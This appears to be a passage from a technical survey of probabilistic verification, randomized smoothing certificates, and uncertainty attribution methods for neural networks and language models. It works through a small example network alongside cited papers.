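The extra computation is negligible, but the gain in deep networks is often small. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raises the first network's value only from 0.0556 to 0.0582. The relaxation limits the gain there, because at a slightly larger ε the linear bound fails even at the unperturbed input.

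The formulas for Gaussian noise are less reliable. The linear bounds hold only within ε of the input, so Weng and colleagues set each standard deviation to at most ε/3. With a standard deviation of ε/3, a single pixel stays within that range 99.7% of the time, but all 784 pixels of an MNIST image do so only about 12% of the time if their errors are independent. The paper presents these formulas as approximations, and they shouldn't count as guarantees.

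### Splitting the neurons' states

A loose linear bound can be tightened by branch and bound, as in the worst case. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the state of a neuron and add up the probabilities of the cases. In the example, one split on h2 is enough:

- If x1 is at least x2, y is 2·x2, which is never below 1.8, so we always approve.
- If x1 is less than x2, y is x1 + x2, and we refuse in 0.83% of all cases.

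The guaranteed probability of approval rises from 83% to 99.2%, which is the exact value. In general, the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each case and splits the case where they are furthest apart. It stops once the total of the lower limits reaches the required probability or the total of the upper limits falls below it. For ReLU networks it always stops eventually, provided the program can compute the probability of each case exactly.

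Wang and Tsiotras required a probability of 0.95 and allowed 120 seconds per problem. For the image networks, they used Gaussian noise scaled so that 99.7% of it fell within a radius of 0.02 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of problems that each method settled, with the average time for the better of two BaB-prob versions. PV, an earlier method by Boetius and colleagues, splits the input space.

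| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% (0.25 s) |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% (65 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 50% | 43% | 100% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% (85 s) |
| safeNLP, 30 inputs | 35% | 42% | 99.8% (1 s) |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% (64 s) |

PROVEN needed at most 0.05 seconds on these networks. The image problems were easier than full robustness because each involved confusion with only one wrong class, chosen at random.

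The results also carry a small statistical risk, because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case from 100,000 samples. Computing it exactly requires integrating over a many-sided region, which is slow with hundreds of inputs. Their confidence in the answer was above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the settled problems.

### Splitting the input space

Splitting the inputs works better on ACAS Xu, which has only five. It also avoids the difficult integrals, because when the errors are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one probability per input.

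Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes, which they call hulls, and use CROWN to look for boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The safe boxes' total probability is a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the unsafe boxes' total is an upper limit. To help choose where to cut, the method samples points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and fits a regression tree to them. It then repeats this on the undecided box with the highest probability.

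In the example, we approve every input with x1 of at least 0.6, which is 96.7% of all inputs. Among the rest, we approve every input with x2 of at least 1, which is another 1.7% of all inputs. The remaining box contains both approvals and refusals, so the probability of approval is between 98.3% and 100%. The boundary between approvals and refusals is diagonal, so further cuts narrow this range but never reduce it to a single value.

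On nine ACAS Xu networks with six layers of 50 neurons, the final range was between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide after 47 to 386 seconds. An older tool, ProbStar, took 145 to 747 seconds and produced wider ranges, and plain branch and bound hadn't finished after two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons, the method took 13 to 34 seconds, but the ranges were 8 to 65 points wide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the computation can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Even the narrowest range, from 98.5% to 100%, allows a failure rate of up to 1.5%, which is far too high for collision avoidance.

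### Bounding the whole distribution

The methods so far answer the question for one threshold. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the cumulative distribution function, the probability that the output is at most t, for every t. In each region where a ReLU network is linear, the method integrates the input density over the part where the output is at most t. The result is exact if the density is piecewise polynomial. The method approximates other densities, such as a truncated Gaussian, from above and below. Similarly, it bounds networks with other activation functions between two ReLU networks. Finer approximations bring the bounds as close to the true function as desired.

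The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the experiments are small. On a diabetes network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons and one noisy input, the bounds were 0.013 apart on average. On iris and wine data with one to three noisy inputs, the average gap ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. Kofnov and colleagues give no run times and leave larger networks for future work.

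They also report that Monte Carlo estimates from 100 million samples often fell outside the bounds, at 7 of 20 points in the diabetes test. Sampling error can explain many of these misses. The standard error is at most 0.00005, but many of the misses occur where the function is flat and the bounds nearly touch.

### How far plain sampling goes

Sampling can also give a guarantee, with a stated confidence. If the true probability of keeping the decision were below 0.95, the chance of seeing 180 unchanged decisions in a row would be less than 0.01%. So 180 such runs establish the 0.95 threshold with 99.99% confidence, on a network of any size. If the decision changed in some runs, more would be needed, but usually still only hundreds or thousands.

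This is a serious objection to BaB-prob as tested, since its answers also hold only with a stated confidence. Wang and Tsiotras aim to settle the question with certainty, but their experiments show only that splitting neurons beats other analytic methods on larger inputs. They don't show that it beats sampling. Analytic methods are easier to justify when failures are very rare, because sampling needs about 9.2 million runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million at the same confidence.

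### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the noise is a tool. Take any classifier f and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often for the noisy copies. Suppose that at some input x, this is class A, with probability p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A for every input closer to x than

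R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian stays below with probability p. The argument has four steps:

1. Moving x by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d.
2. We know only p, so we look for the f that loses the most from this shift. It returns A where the original cloud is densest relative to the shifted one. That ratio falls steadily in the direction of the shift, so the worst f returns A on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to it.
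3. For A to have probability p before the shift, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. After the shift, the boundary is d closer to the centre of the cloud, and A has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This is above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. If p is 0.9, R falls to 0.64.

For the worked network at (2, 1) with σ = 0.5, f approves with probability 0.691, which gives R = 0.249. The nearest point that the original network refuses is 0.25 away. The two distances almost agree because the boundary is straight near this point, and Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier the radius equals the distance to the boundary. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii from the same p.

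The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks far too large for a verifier. But the certificate covers only g, not f itself, and doesn't show that the decision is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* applies the same procedure to inputs altered by an attacker, to measure how large a ball around each one is certain to be misclassified.

### The sampling step

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it. The program guesses the class A from a small batch of noisy copies, then runs f on n fresh copies and counts how often f returns A. From this count it calculates a lower confidence limit for p, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α. Putting the limit into the formula gives a radius that is valid with confidence 1 − α. If the limit is one half or less, the program issues no certificate.

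With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, if 990 of 1,000 copies return A, the limit is about 0.976 and the radius is 0.99 instead of 1.16. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies return A, the radius is within 0.02 of 1.16. Sampling also caps the radius. When all n copies return A, the limit is α^(1/n), so the radius is at most 1.23 for 1,000 copies, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. A hundred times more computation therefore raises the maximum radius by only about half.

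α is the chance that an unlucky sample gives an invalid limit. It is not an attacker's chance of success, because when the limit is valid, no change within the radius alters g's decision.

### What smoothing costs

The first cost is computation, because even an ordinary prediction from g takes many runs of f. The second is accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured both ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius:

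| Radius | σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the picture, which lowers p. These figures date from 2019, when smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later improvements, including training f on adversarial examples and choosing σ to maximise the radius.

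The third drawback is that the guarantee is weak for some ways of measuring distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a region extending beyond the Euclidean ball of radius R from the class probabilities alone. A box that lets each of the d input values change by up to ε fits inside this ball only if ε is at most R/√d. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of 0.003 per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The same radius covers about five steps per value for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values. Larger pictures can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which partly offsets this weakness. Researchers have also tried other noise distributions, and the 2022 overview mentions an asymmetric version that certifies stretched regions.

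### Sensor noise or an adversary

For sensor noise, the useful guarantee is an upper limit on the probability that the measured noise changes the decision. Sampling is enough when a failure rate of a few percent or a few per thousand is acceptable. With only a few inputs, hulls or distribution bounds can remove the statistical uncertainty. The smoothing radius is of little use here, because small random errors in many inputs add up to a large total. An error with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 150,528 values has a Euclidean length of about 3.9, far outside a radius of 1.16. But if the sensor noise has the same σ as the smoothing noise, the lower limit for p is already the guarantee we want for f.

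An adversary could submit (0.5, 0.9) in the uniform example, so we need a worst-case certificate to guard against one. A verifier can provide it if the network is small enough or was trained for verification. For larger networks, smoothing is an option if Euclidean distance reasonably measures what the attacker can do and there is time to run the network thousands of times.

Probability limits also depend on using the right input distribution. If the distribution leaves out the skipped fields, the limit can be far too low.

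## Which inputs make the network uncertain about a decision?

Noisy inputs are one reason to doubt an output. Another is that the weights may be wrong, because other weights would have fitted the training data equally well. For example, the worked network and the rule y = 2·x2 fit the training data equally well, but at (0, 1), where the applicant skipped a field, the network gives 1 and the rule gives 2. The decision therefore depends on which of the two we trained.

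If we treat the two as an ensemble, their disagreement measures the uncertainty at each input. Uncertainty attribution then divides that uncertainty between x1 and x2.

### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates disagreement of this kind from noise in the data. Let W stand for the weights, which we treat as random because the data leave several choices open. Then

Var(y) = Var_W(E[y | W]) + E_W(Var[y | W]).

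For given weights, E[y | W] is the predicted mean and Var[y | W] is the predicted noise variance. The first term is the variance of the predicted means and measures epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average predicted noise variance and measures aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose that at (0, 1) the network predicts 1 with a noise variance of 0.1, and the rule predicts 2 with a noise variance of 0.3. If the two are weighted equally, the epistemic part is 0.25, the aleatoric part is 0.2 and the total is 0.45.

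An ensemble estimates both terms from its members' outputs. Each member needs an extra output for the noise, since otherwise the ensemble gives only the first term. MC dropout gets its members by running a single network repeatedly with different neurons switched off each time, and a Bayesian neural network draws them from its distribution over the weights.

These methods detect epistemic uncertainty only when their members disagree. If every member had learned y = 2·x2, they would all approve (0, 1), and the epistemic estimate would be zero, leaving no uncertainty to attribute to the inputs, although the training data support that decision no better than before.

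### Inputs that affect only the uncertainty

The inputs that determine a prediction need not be the ones that make it uncertain. Near (0, 1), the average output of our two members is (x1 + 3·x2)/2, so x2 has three times the effect of x1. The standard deviation of their outputs is (x2 − x1)/2, so both inputs affect it equally, but in opposite directions.

Some inputs affect only the uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, test their method on the function

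y = 7·sin(x1) + 3·|cos(x2/2)|·ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The mean of y depends only on x1 and the size of the noise only on x2. An ordinary feature attribution would correctly give x2 a score of zero, so a reader would never learn that x2 controls the noise.

They also report a real example, in which a network estimates the wear of a ship's gas turbine. The air temperature and pressure at the compressor inlet are constant throughout the data. They have almost no effect on the trained network's estimate, but its epistemic uncertainty is very sensitive to both. Training can't determine the weight of a constant input, because the constant terms in the network can cancel its effect. Ensemble members with different weights can therefore agree at the usual value but disagree everywhere else.

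### Derivatives of the uncertainty

The method that produced these results differentiates the uncertainty instead of the prediction. Depeweg and colleagues use a Bayesian network with one additional input, a random number z that stands for everything nobody measured. For each test point, the calculation is as follows:

1. Draw 200 sets of weights and run the network with 200 values of z for each set.
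2. Average the outputs for each set of weights. The standard deviation of these 200 averages is the epistemic uncertainty.
3. Calculate the variance of the outputs within each set and average the 200 results. The square root is the aleatoric uncertainty.
4. Differentiate both quantities with respect to each input, and average the absolute values over the test points.

On the toy function, the epistemic uncertainty came from x1 and the aleatoric uncertainty from x2. When an input has a high epistemic sensitivity, Depeweg and colleagues recommend keeping it in the range where the model's uncertainty is low. A high aleatoric sensitivity is a reason to look for unmeasured variables that interact with the input. In power station data, air temperature and pressure had the highest aleatoric sensitivity, probably because they affect combustion in ways that the other measurements don't capture.

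Derivatives can miss an input's effect on uncertainty, just as they can miss its effect on predictions. At (2, 1) our two members agree at every nearby point, so the derivatives of the epistemic uncertainty are zero, even though lowering x1 to 0 would make the members disagree. A derivative also measures how the uncertainty changes with an input, which can differ from how much the input contributes to it. The noise in the toy function peaks at x2 = 0, so its derivative there is zero. Averaging over many test points hides this problem in a global ranking, but using the derivative to explain a single decision would be misleading.

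### Tracing the output variance back to the inputs

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* (Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to run moment matching in reverse. During training, every input gets the same small variance, 0.01, and the network learns to produce a large output variance where its errors are large. To explain a prediction, the method freezes the weights and sets a target for the output variance, which rises from 1.1 to 2.5 times the calculated value. An optimiser adjusts the input variances until the output variance reaches the target, while keeping the output mean the same. The inputs whose variances grow most get the highest "uncertainty gap" scores.

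The researchers tried this on a network that estimates the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, using 5,875 recordings of people with early Parkinson's. The highest-scoring input was a measure of variation in loudness for a patient with mild symptoms, and a measure of variation in pitch for one with severe symptoms. They argue that an expert can use such scores to check a model, and would be suspicious if age or sex had the highest score, since people are unlikely to record those wrongly.

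The second experiment is more convincing because the answer was known. Two of the 29 inputs in its data on household energy use were random numbers. Their ordinary relevance scores were low, but according to the gap scores they were the main source of the large output variances. Retraining the network without them reduced those variances significantly, although the paper gives no figure.

The scores can be wrong because this propagation method ignores covariances. For small noise at (2, 1), the variance of the worked network's output is 4 times the variance of x2, and x1 contributes nothing. Without the covariance between h1 and h2, the calculated variance is twice the sum of the input variances. If each input variance is 0.01, both formulas give 0.04, so the error wouldn't show in the total. But the optimiser would raise both variances equally, and x1 would get half of the uncertainty. Even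 with correct propagation, many combinations of input variances produce the same output variance, so the result depends on where the optimiser starts. Thiagarajan and colleagues say that the adjusted variances don't describe the real world.

### Explaining a variance output

For aleatoric uncertainty there is a simpler approach. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give the network a second output for the noise variance and apply an existing attribution method to that output. The network learns both outputs by minimising

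log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²,

where μ is the predicted mean and σ² the predicted variance. Suppose the squared error averages 4 for a certain kind of input. The average loss is 4.00 if the network predicts a variance of 1, 3.02 if it predicts 16 and 2.39 if it predicts 4. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error.

Training both outputs from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues first train the mean with the ordinary squared error and then switch to the full loss. This also lets the owner of an existing network add a variance output to its last layer and fine-tune it.

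In a test with artificial data, 70 inputs determined the mean and five others determined the noise. SHAP applied to the variance output ranked the five noise inputs highest, while SHAP applied to the mean output found none of them. A second test used pictures with two digits, a white one that set the mean of the label and a grey one that set its noise. Most attribution methods correctly attributed the uncertainty mainly to the grey digit, but integrated gradients attributed similar amounts to both. The attribution method therefore still needs to be chosen carefully when a network has a variance output.

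The network learns the variance output from all errors, not just those caused by noise. If the mean output misses a bend in the data, the errors there are large and the predicted variance rises, so the attribution would present poor fit as noise. Training also doesn't control the variance output far from the training data, so at (0, 1) both of our members could predict very little noise while disagreeing about the decision.

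### When ensemble members disagree about the reasons

For epistemic uncertainty, we can instead compute an ordinary feature attribution for each ensemble member and see how the attributions vary. One of the two common attribution methods here is integrated gradients, which we used earlier. Its scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, because the changes along a path sum to the total change.

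The other, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output backwards through the network as relevance. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. At (2, 1), the output 2 is 3 − 1, so h1 gets 3 and h2 gets −1. Since h1's sum is 2 + 1, it passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. Since h2's sum is 2 − 1, it passes −2 to x1 and 1 to x2. In total, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 2, the same as with integrated gradients. A common variant first increases all positive weights by a fixed percentage, which makes the results less erratic when large contributions cancel. With an increase of 20%, x1 gets 0.53 and x2 gets 1.47.

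An ensemble might have two members whose attributions for the inputs x1 and x2 are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both members predict 4, so the variance of the prediction is zero. But each input's score is 3 in one member and 1 in the other, which is a variance of 1. The two scores move in opposite directions, with a covariance of −1, so the variance of their sum is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0.

If the attributions were (3, 3) and (1, 1), each input's score would still have a variance of 1:

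| Attributions | Predictions | Variance of each score | Covariance | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 and 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (3, 3) and (1, 1) | 6 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Whether the members agree on a prediction or differ widely depends entirely on the combination of the two inputs, so we couldn't tell these cases apart by looking at each input separately.

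In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) propose explaining uncertainty with the whole covariance matrix of the ensemble members' attributions. If each member's attributions add up to its prediction, the entries of the matrix add up to the variance of the prediction across members. An input that no member uses has zero variance and zero covariance with every other input. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) adds that the method is valid only if the attribution is also linear in the prediction.

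A matrix is hard to read when there are many inputs, so Bley and colleagues offer two summaries. One keeps only the diagonal, and the other adds to each diagonal entry half of every pair term that involves that input. In the first row of the table, the diagonal gives 1 and 1, while the second summary gives 0 and 0. The zeros add up to the correct total but hide that the members reach the same prediction for different reasons. For example, if the members are y = 3·x1 + x2 and y = x1 + 3·x2, both predict 4 at the input (1, 1), but they predict 3 and 1 if x2 drops to 0. For linear members like these, a diagonal entry is the variance that would remain if all other inputs were zero. The diagonal gave better results when the researchers removed inputs in order of their scores, perhaps because removing inputs breaks up the pairs anyway.

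With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes none of the uncertainty to our skipped field. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), it gives (0, 1) for the worked network and (0, 2) for the rule. Because x1 never changes, its attribution is zero in both, and x2 gets all of the uncertainty. If we start from the ordinary application (2, 1), the attributions are (−1, 0) and (0, 0), and x1 gets all of it. We want the second answer, because the missing entry causes the two members to disagree. LRP also assigns no relevance to an input that is exactly zero. Bley and colleagues avoided this in one application by replacing every input x with the four numbers 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, which can't all be zero.

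That application concerned German electricity prices. They trained ten networks on data from 2019 and examined three days in February 2020, when a storm caused extremely high wind power generation. The strongest interactions were between high renewable production and low demand around midnight. This led them to consider residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. Over the whole month, the ensemble was more uncertain when residual demand was low. A list of single inputs would have included both variables but wouldn't have pointed to their difference. They interpret the ensemble's variance as price volatility. But volatility is noise in the data, while disagreement between networks mostly reflects what the networks haven't learned. A storm that the training data didn't cover could produce the same pattern.

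A second application used five image classifiers trained without any pictures of people wearing glasses, and a copy that was then fine-tuned on the missing pictures. The explanation attributed much of the uncertainty about faces with glasses to the glasses before fine-tuning, and much less afterwards. The same happened with hats. The check covered only the 100 pictures whose uncertainty fell most, so it shows that the method can find a gap in the training data when the gap has a large effect.

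### Shapley values for entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a number or a class is, so it can be used for outputs that variance doesn't suit. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693, while one that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.06.

InfoSHAP, a method from Watson and colleagues (2023), applies the Shapley value to entropy. As restated in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026), it values a group of inputs by keeping them at their actual values, filling in the other inputs from background data, and averaging the entropy of the resulting predictions. The Shapley formula then averages how much adding each input changes this value, over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

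Suppose the noise variance is 16 if two inputs are both high and 1 otherwise, and each input is high half of the time, independently. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so it is 1.386 higher when both inputs are high than in the other cases. Averaged over all cases, it is 0.347 above that lower level. For a case in which both inputs are high, fixing the first raises the average to 0.693, and fixing the second as well raises it to 1.386. The two inputs share the total increase equally, so each gets a score of 0.520. The scores add up to 1.040, which is how much more uncertain this case is than the average one. An input that made every case equally uncertain would get zero, so these scores are better at explaining why a case is unusually uncertain than why it is uncertain at all.

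Koenen and colleagues extend the method to networks that predict several numbers at once, such as the temperature in each hour of the next day. They define three versions:

- The marginal version explains the entropy of each hour separately.
- The sequential version explains what uncertainty remains about each hour once the earlier hours are known.
- The joint version explains the entropy of the whole forecast. Its scores are the sums of the sequential ones.

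The versions differ when an input affects how the hours vary together. For example, an input might raise the correlation between two hours from 0 to 0.92 while the variance of each stays at 1. The entropy of each hour doesn't change, so the marginal version gives the input a score of zero. The joint entropy falls by 0.94, because knowing one hour now reveals much of the other. In a test with artificial data, an input that controlled only the correlation got zero in the marginal version and a large negative score for its effect on the dependence.

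An input with a negative joint score can still make the forecast less useful. When the correlation rises to 0.92, the variance of the sum of the two hours rises from 2 to 3.84, so the input increases the uncertainty for a planner who needs the day's total, even though it lowers the joint entropy. Koenen and colleagues help readers notice such cases by separating the effect on dependence from the effect on the individual hours. In their example of bicycle rentals on a weekend, the morning temperature lowered the uncertainty of the whole forecast and made the two-hour periods more dependent on each other.

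The entropy versions don't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty unless the model already does. They also depend on how one fills in the missing inputs, and the computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### The nearest input that makes the model certain

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), introduced by Antorán and colleagues in 2021, instead shows what would have to change in an input for the network to be certain. It is unrelated to a later fact-checking system of the same name. An optimiser searches the outputs of a generative model trained on the same data for an input that is close to the original but has low uncertainty. The explanation is the difference between the two inputs. Restricting the search to the generative model's outputs keeps the result realistic. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower the uncertainty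 with meaningless changes to individual pixels.

At (0, 1), the nearest point where our two members agree is (0.5, 0.5). Both predict 1 there, so we would refuse the application with certainty. If only x1 may change, the nearest such point is (1, 1), where both predict 2 and we would approve with certainty. Such a counterfactual shows how changing the input could remove the uncertainty, but not which decision is right. If the applicant skipped the field for x1, it makes sense to ask them for its true value.

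In a user study of CLUE by Antorán and colleagues, participants saw examples of uncertain inputs together with certain ones, then judged whether the model would be certain about new inputs. Those shown CLUE's examples judged more accurately than those shown examples chosen by other methods. This is good evidence that CLUE's examples help people recognize when a model is uncertain, but the study didn't test whether they help people make better decisions.

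CLUE's main drawback is its generative model, whose biases can enter the explanation, as Bley and colleagues point out. Iversen and colleagues add that CLUE needs a separate optimisation for every input. CLUE is also little help for inputs the network is already certain about, because there is hardly any uncertainty left to reduce.

### An application to medical diagnosis

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, measure uncertainty in another way. Most networks compress an input into a shorter list of features and predict from that list. The researchers train an additional network, a decoder, to rebuild the input from the same features. The decoder does this badly for inputs unlike the training data, and predictions for those inputs are also likely to be wrong. Their method, egRUE, multiplies each input variable's rebuilding error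 by that variable's share of an ordinary feature attribution. The sum of these products is the prediction's uncertainty, and the individual products explain it by showing how much each variable contributes.

The tests covered four kinds of data: health records with lung cancer as the outcome (17,464 people, 1.9% of them with cancer), similar records for colorectal cancer (20,689 people, 2.6%), 109,309 retina scans and 17,092 images of blood cells. If we pick one wrong and one correct prediction at random, egRUE gives the wrong one the higher uncertainty 84%, 81%, 79% and 93% of the time, respectively. On the cancer records, this is hardly better than the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which needs no extra network and reaches 81% on both. egRUE's advantage is larger on the images, but the researchers had added images from other sources to those test sets, which favours a method that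 detects unfamiliar inputs.

In one case the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank. The total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes or no was not enough and that one must know how much the man smokes. That is sensible, but the score measures how badly the decoder rebuilt an entry that matters to the prediction, not whether the entry is detailed enough. Two patients with identical records always get the same score, even if only one has cancer. The method can therefore miss aleatoric uncertainty in patients whose records look ordinary.

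Five medical experts then judged the model's predictions for nine pictures of blood cells. They saw the uncertainty score first and the explanation afterwards. With the score alone, they still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. The explanations tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with a high uncertainty score. The effect was mixed when the prediction was wrong but the score was low. In four such answers, the explanation made an expert more confident in the wrong prediction because it matched the expert's own doubts about the picture. The study had only five participants and no separate control group, so the results are preliminary.

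### Uncertain answers from language models

A language model's input is text, which has no measurement error to propagate. Researchers instead change the prompt, or the model's internal representation of it, and measure how the answers vary.

The method most similar to the earlier ones adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or parts of words) inside the model. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds the noise to the question and a finished answer, then calculates the variance of each answer token's log-probability. This shows where in a chain of reasoning the model is sensitive, but not which part of the question is responsible, because the noise is added to all the tokens at once.

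Other methods reword the question. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses the original wording and nine paraphrases. If the model knows the answer, it should give the same one every time. But answers that vary between equivalent wordings may indicate either uncertainty or sensitivity to phrasing, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) notes. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) leaves the question unchanged and infers the source of the uncertainty from repeated answers. Repeated answers also differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) replaces the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with three sources: ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in choosing words.

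To isolate ambiguity, one can clarify the question instead of paraphrasing it. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) introduced the approach. A model writes several clarifications of the prompt and answers each one. The entropy of all the answers together then splits into two parts:

total entropy = information that the clarification gives about the answer + average entropy after clarification.

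The first part measures ambiguity, and most of the second comes from what the model doesn't know. This resembles the law of total variance, except that the prompt now varies while the model stays the same. "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the British series, which ended in 2003, or the American one, which ended in 2013. If both readings are equally likely and the model knows both dates, the total entropy is 0.693. Clarifying the question reduces the entropy to zero, so all of it comes from ambiguity.

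Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) object in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers also depend on which facts the model has learned. A model that has learned only about the American series might answer 2013 for both readings, so the entropy would be zero and the ambiguity would go unnoticed. Conversely, if a model answers differently when a clarification is only reworded, a clear question looks ambiguous. Their method therefore doesn't use the answers. It groups the clarifications by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which for *The Office* is 0.693 whichever facts the model has learned.

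On three benchmarks, the method from Nahum and colleagues scored 63.3 at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, compared with 60.9 for methods that use answers, where 50 is chance. Both scores are poor and the gain is small, but the new method generates only a quarter to a twenty-sixth as much text. It can also count ambiguity that doesn't affect the answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether we measure to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. Nahum and colleagues want to detect such cases because the difference might matter later in the conversation. But this kind of ambiguity doesn't explain why a model is uncertain about a particular answer, so an explanation still needs the answers.

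*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) uses a language model's answers to find which phrases cause the uncertainty. In one example, a man wearing a suit enters a bank, and the model has to decide whether he wants to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river. One language model finds the ambiguous phrases, and another writes possible meanings for each. A third answers the question for every combination of meanings, and a fourth groups the answers that mean the same thing.

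Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is yes only for a customer in a financial institution. The answers have an entropy of 0.562. Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.216 of it, and clarifying the other afterwards removes the remaining 0.347. If we credited each phrase with what it removes when it comes last, the total would be 0.693, which is more than the original entropy. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each phrase 0.281.

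This is more helpful to a user than a single uncertainty score because it shows what to clarify. Lee and colleagues report the best results so far at detecting ambiguity on two benchmarks, and they also use the method to find underspecified statements in medical conversations. However, the calculation assumes that the meanings of different phrases are independent. In their example, if the man is a bank robber, the riverbank is no longer a plausible reading, but the method still counts that combination. Each additional phrase with two meanings also doubles the number of combinations.

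## Can a proof of robustness yield an explanation?

The attributions described so far give each input a score, but these scores don't guarantee anything about the decision. A verifier can prove that a decision stays the same throughout a perturbation region. With a slightly different query, it can also find a set of inputs to hold fixed so that the decision stays the same however the others vary. Several research groups present this set as an explanation of the decision.

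### Sufficient explanations

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) defines a sufficient explanation for an input x and a radius ε. A set S of input features is sufficient if, for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, replacing the values of x′ on S with those of x gives an input that the network assigns to the same class as x.

The set of all inputs always passes, because fixing them all leaves nothing to vary. Researchers therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation, one that loses its guarantee if we remove any input from it. A minimal set need not be the smallest possible. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three inputs where the first alone is a minimal set, and so are the second and third together.

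Suppose both inputs of the worked network can move by up to 0.5 from (2, 1). If both are free, x2 can fall to 0.5, where y is 1 and we refuse the application. If x2 stays at 1, x1 is always larger than x2, so y stays at 2. Fixing x1 instead doesn't prevent a refusal, since x2 can still fall to 0.5. The only minimal explanation is therefore x2.

If the inputs can move by up to 2, x1 can fall to 0, where we refuse the application even with x2 at 1. Now both inputs must stay fixed. The explanation depends on the perturbation region:

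| How far each input can move | Minimal sufficient explanation |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Empty |
| More than 0.25, up to 1.5 | x2 |
| More than 1.5 | x1 and x2 |

The explanation has to include the range, because a reader who sees only "x2" might conclude that skipping the field for x1 would have made no difference.

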